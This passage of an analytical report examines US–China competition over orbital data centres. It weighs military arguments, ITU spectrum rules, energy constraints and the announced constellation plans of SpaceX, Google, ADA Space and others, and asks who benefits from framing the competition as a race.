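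NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, makes the fullest strategic case. It argues that China is building orbital computing into its military plans, and that the United States may need secure computers in orbit even if they cost more than those on the ground. Satellites could keep analysing intelligence during an attack on power grids or ground stations. A network of many satellites would also be hard to destroy, because it could keep working after losing a few. By the same reasoning, the very large docked structures in the Beijing institute's plan would be easier targets.

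The paper is much less convincing about what China's satellites do now. It attributes jamming, cyberattacks and manoeuvres against other satellites to the Three-Body Computing Constellation, but its source is a general assessment of threats in space. Published descriptions of the first 12 satellites list processors, cameras, laser links and X-ray detectors, not jamming equipment. The satellites could carry secret equipment, but the paper gives no evidence that they do.

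NSDPI also treats several Chinese projects as parts of one national programme. It puts the constellation at more than 2,000 satellites, which is close to ADA Space's target and about twice Zhejiang Lab's. It also presents the Beijing institute's timetable as the Chinese state's. These mistakes make China's effort look more unified than it is, but they do not weaken the argument that on-board processing is useful to armed forces.

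Data centres in orbit are harder to justify on military grounds. NSDPI cites a model by the engineer Andrew McCalip in which a one-gigawatt data centre costs $135.6 billion over five years in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground, excluding the chips. The model probably overstates the cost for a dawn-dusk orbit, because it assumes the satellites are in sunlight only 60 per cent of the time. Even so, an army that mainly wants to find ships quickly needs a capable computer beside each camera rather than a gigawatt data centre. The military argument therefore applies much more to satellites like ADA Space's first group than to Suncatcher.

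### Competition for orbits and radio frequencies

NSDPI argues that countries that launch early will gain an advantage in orbits and radio spectrum that latecomers will struggle to match. Governments file plans for satellite networks with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and later applicants generally have to avoid interfering with earlier ones. An early filing is therefore valuable even before the satellites exist.

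The ITU limits how long anyone can hold a place this way. An operator normally has seven years to start using the frequencies. For large constellations in the main commercial bands, it must then launch 10 per cent of the satellites within two years of that deadline, half within five and all within seven. An operator that misses these targets has to scale back its filing, so a country cannot keep its claim to thousands of satellites without launching them.

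Proposals have come from both countries. SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and the FCC accepted the application for review on 4 February 2026, five days after receiving it. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported this alongside proposals China had submitted to the ITU in January.

Radio spectrum may matter less for orbital data centres than for satellite internet, because satellites that exchange most of their data by laser need radio mainly for control and contact with the ground. Physical space is a more serious problem. Satellites in near-polar orbits cross paths near the poles, and debris from one collision could hit satellites from any country.

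Conflicts over this crowding do not always follow national lines. In May 2026 NASA objected to a constellation planned by Blue Origin, an American company, partly because it could interfere with crewed spaceflight. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* warns that poorer countries could be shut out. If it is right, those countries have more to lose from early filings than China or the United States.

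### Different aims and different shortages

The computing satellites China has flown so far mostly process data from space, while Suncatcher is meant to process data from Earth. Ling (2026), in *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit*, draws the same contrast between China and SpaceX, which sees orbit as a way around limits on the ground. Projects that do different jobs can both succeed, so it makes little sense to ask which is winning.

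But this difference applies more to the satellites already in orbit than to the planned ones. ADA Space wants to serve robots and vehicles on Earth, and in June 2026 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to develop a cloud service with it. The Beijing institute wants its centres to match the cost of computing on the ground by 2030, a target that would matter little if the centres only sorted satellite images. If these plans go ahead, Chinese satellites will increasingly do the same work that Google and SpaceX plan for theirs.

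Electricity is a better reason to doubt that the two countries are in the same race. According to figures in Nikkei Asia, American data centres have a capacity of 29.2 gigawatts and account for 6 per cent of the country's grid, while China's have 8.5 gigawatts and account for 0.8 per cent. NSDPI adds that China was using only 20 to 30 per cent of its data-centre capacity, although that estimate dates from early 2025 and demand for AI has grown since.

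Some Chinese organisations nevertheless cite energy as a reason to put computers in orbit. CASC's proposal would move part of computing's energy burden into space, according to Techstrong.it. Liu Yaoqi, the chief executive of Zhongke Tiansuan, told Xinhua that sunlight could power computers in orbit "almost for free". *China launches space computing hub as SpaceX gears up for historic IPO* (Jiang, 2026) describes a new Beijing research institute as part of the city's attempt to "leapfrog energy bottlenecks".

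These statements may anticipate shortages in the 2030s, but they do not fit China's current position very well. The 16 gigawatts in the Beijing plan would be almost twice the capacity of all the country's data centres today. Good AI chips are also harder for China to get than electricity, and chips in orbit are difficult to repair and impossible to reuse elsewhere. The plan probably has more to do with building up the space industry than with an urgent need for power.

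Google's project does not look like a response to China. Travis Beals told Nikkei Asia that he had spent two years trying to dismiss the idea before concluding that he couldn't. Google announced Suncatcher in November 2025, so the work probably began well before ADA Space's launch in May 2025. Suncatcher is still a research project. The Space Review wrote that Google planned to launch about 80 satellites by 2027, but that number probably comes from the example cluster in Google's paper, not from its launch plans.

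The two countries' companies also have limited access to each other's markets. American cloud companies cannot operate freely in China, and export controls keep the best American chips out of Chinese data centres. Orbital computing may therefore develop as two mostly separate industries that compete for customers in other countries. Their competition would have no obvious finish line, unlike the race to the Moon. UVA School of Data Science's *The AI Race Is Moving to Space* raises this problem and suggests that winning might mean getting the whole world to use American models, which would depend far more on the models than on where they run.

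### Why SpaceX is a closer match for China's largest plans

Google has not announced a final size for Suncatcher, but several other companies have announced enormous targets. The table compares those targets with what each company had launched or promised.

| Company | Satellites in its plan or application | Progress or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Dreame (China) | 2 million | Announced in March 2026 |
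| SpaceX (US) | Up to 1 million | Full-scale deployment due to start by 2028 |
| Starcloud (US) | Up to 88,000 | Launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025 |
| Blue Origin (US) | 51,600 | Applied to the FCC in March 2026 |
| ADA Space (China) | 2,800 | 20 in orbit |
| Google (US) | No target | One in orbit, with two more planned for 2027 |

The numbers are little help in judging who is ahead. The largest belongs to Dreame, a company best known for robot vacuum cleaners. The figure for Starcloud comes from a little-known web article, *space based ai data centers drive global competition*, and is less certain than the others.

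Starcloud eventually wants to build a gigawatt data centre, but its hardware in orbit is on a very small scale. Taipei Times (2025) describes its first satellite as the size of a refrigerator. Before the launch, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, told The Information that the satellite would have 100 times the processing power of others. That was no longer true by the time it flew, because China had launched 12 computing satellites, the fastest of which can perform 744 trillion operations per second. Starcloud's H100 chip can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is less than three times as many if the Chinese figure is also for 8-bit numbers.

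Blue Origin's proposed constellation, Project Sunrise, is much larger. Like Suncatcher, it would use sun-synchronous orbits, according to Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers*. Both companies that Google has hired for launches are therefore planning competing networks. SpaceX launched Google's prototype in October 2026, and the following month Google announced that it had chosen Blue Origin to launch several larger satellites in 2029.

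SpaceX is the closest American counterpart to the big Chinese projects because its plan is similar and at least as large. Its AI1 satellite is designed for a peak computing load of 150 kilowatts, so a million of them would come to 150 gigawatts. About 6,700 would match one of the Beijing institute's gigawatt centres, and about 107,000 would match all 16. SpaceX also makes its own rockets and satellites, which makes it most like CASC in China, whereas Google has to buy launches from other companies.

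Musk's timetable is also much shorter than Google's. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, quotes Musk's January 2026 prediction that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Beals expects that to take more than five. If China's planners want to keep up with an American competitor, they face much more pressure from Musk's dates than from Google's.

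Many journalists make the same comparison. LeVine's *This Chinese Startup Has Already Put a Data Center In Space* contrasts ADA Space with Musk's merger of SpaceX and xAI. Ng's *AI's next frontier?* (2026), an article about China and the United States, opens with SpaceX's million satellites.

Competition with other American companies is enough to explain SpaceX's plan for data centers in space, most of which it has yet to carry out. *Why does Elon Musk want to put AI data centers in space?*, a Reuters article republished by LexisNexis, describes Musk's main AI rivals as Google, Meta and OpenAI. But competing companies can still serve a national effort, as American aerospace firms did in the 1960s. If the US government starts buying large amounts of computing in orbit, the case for calling this a race between the United States and China will be stronger.

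### Who benefits from calling it a race

SpaceX has the most to gain on the American side. Tokos (2026) argues in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* that the company used an unproven technology to support its share price and could use it to gain more power over competitors that already depend on its rockets. Fear of China could add to that power by making regulators reluctant to slow SpaceX down. NSDPI, for example, argues that the United States must modernise its satellite rules to establish and keep an advantage. Faster licences would also help Google and Blue Origin.

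In China, researchers and local governments use the same language to ask for support. Wang Shangguang, the computer science dean in Beijing, called the country's space computing sector "small, weak and fragmented" and asked for central bodies to coordinate it. The industry ministry set up a committee for space computing in April 2026, with awards of up to 10 million yuan per research project. That is about a third of what ADA Space expects to charge for one satellite, so talk of a race has not yet brought in much money from the ministry.

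Each side also tends to describe the other as better organised, which is useful to anyone arguing for more money or fewer rules at home. City News Service credits the United States with a "highly coordinated" commercial system, while Tom's Hardware points out that SpaceX and Blue Origin are working separately and contrasts them with a unified Chinese effort. NSDPI calls Chinese regulation streamlined in one chapter but blames Chinese licensing for delays in another.

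Chinese institutions can also benefit from talking about cooperation. In Global Times' *Space-based computing could help equalize global access to computing power* (2026), a Chinese scientist says China is in the world's "first tier" but presents orbital computing as a way to share AI more widely. This message could appeal to countries with few data centres. Chinese companies may find customers there, and American officials fear that these countries will become more dependent on Chinese systems.
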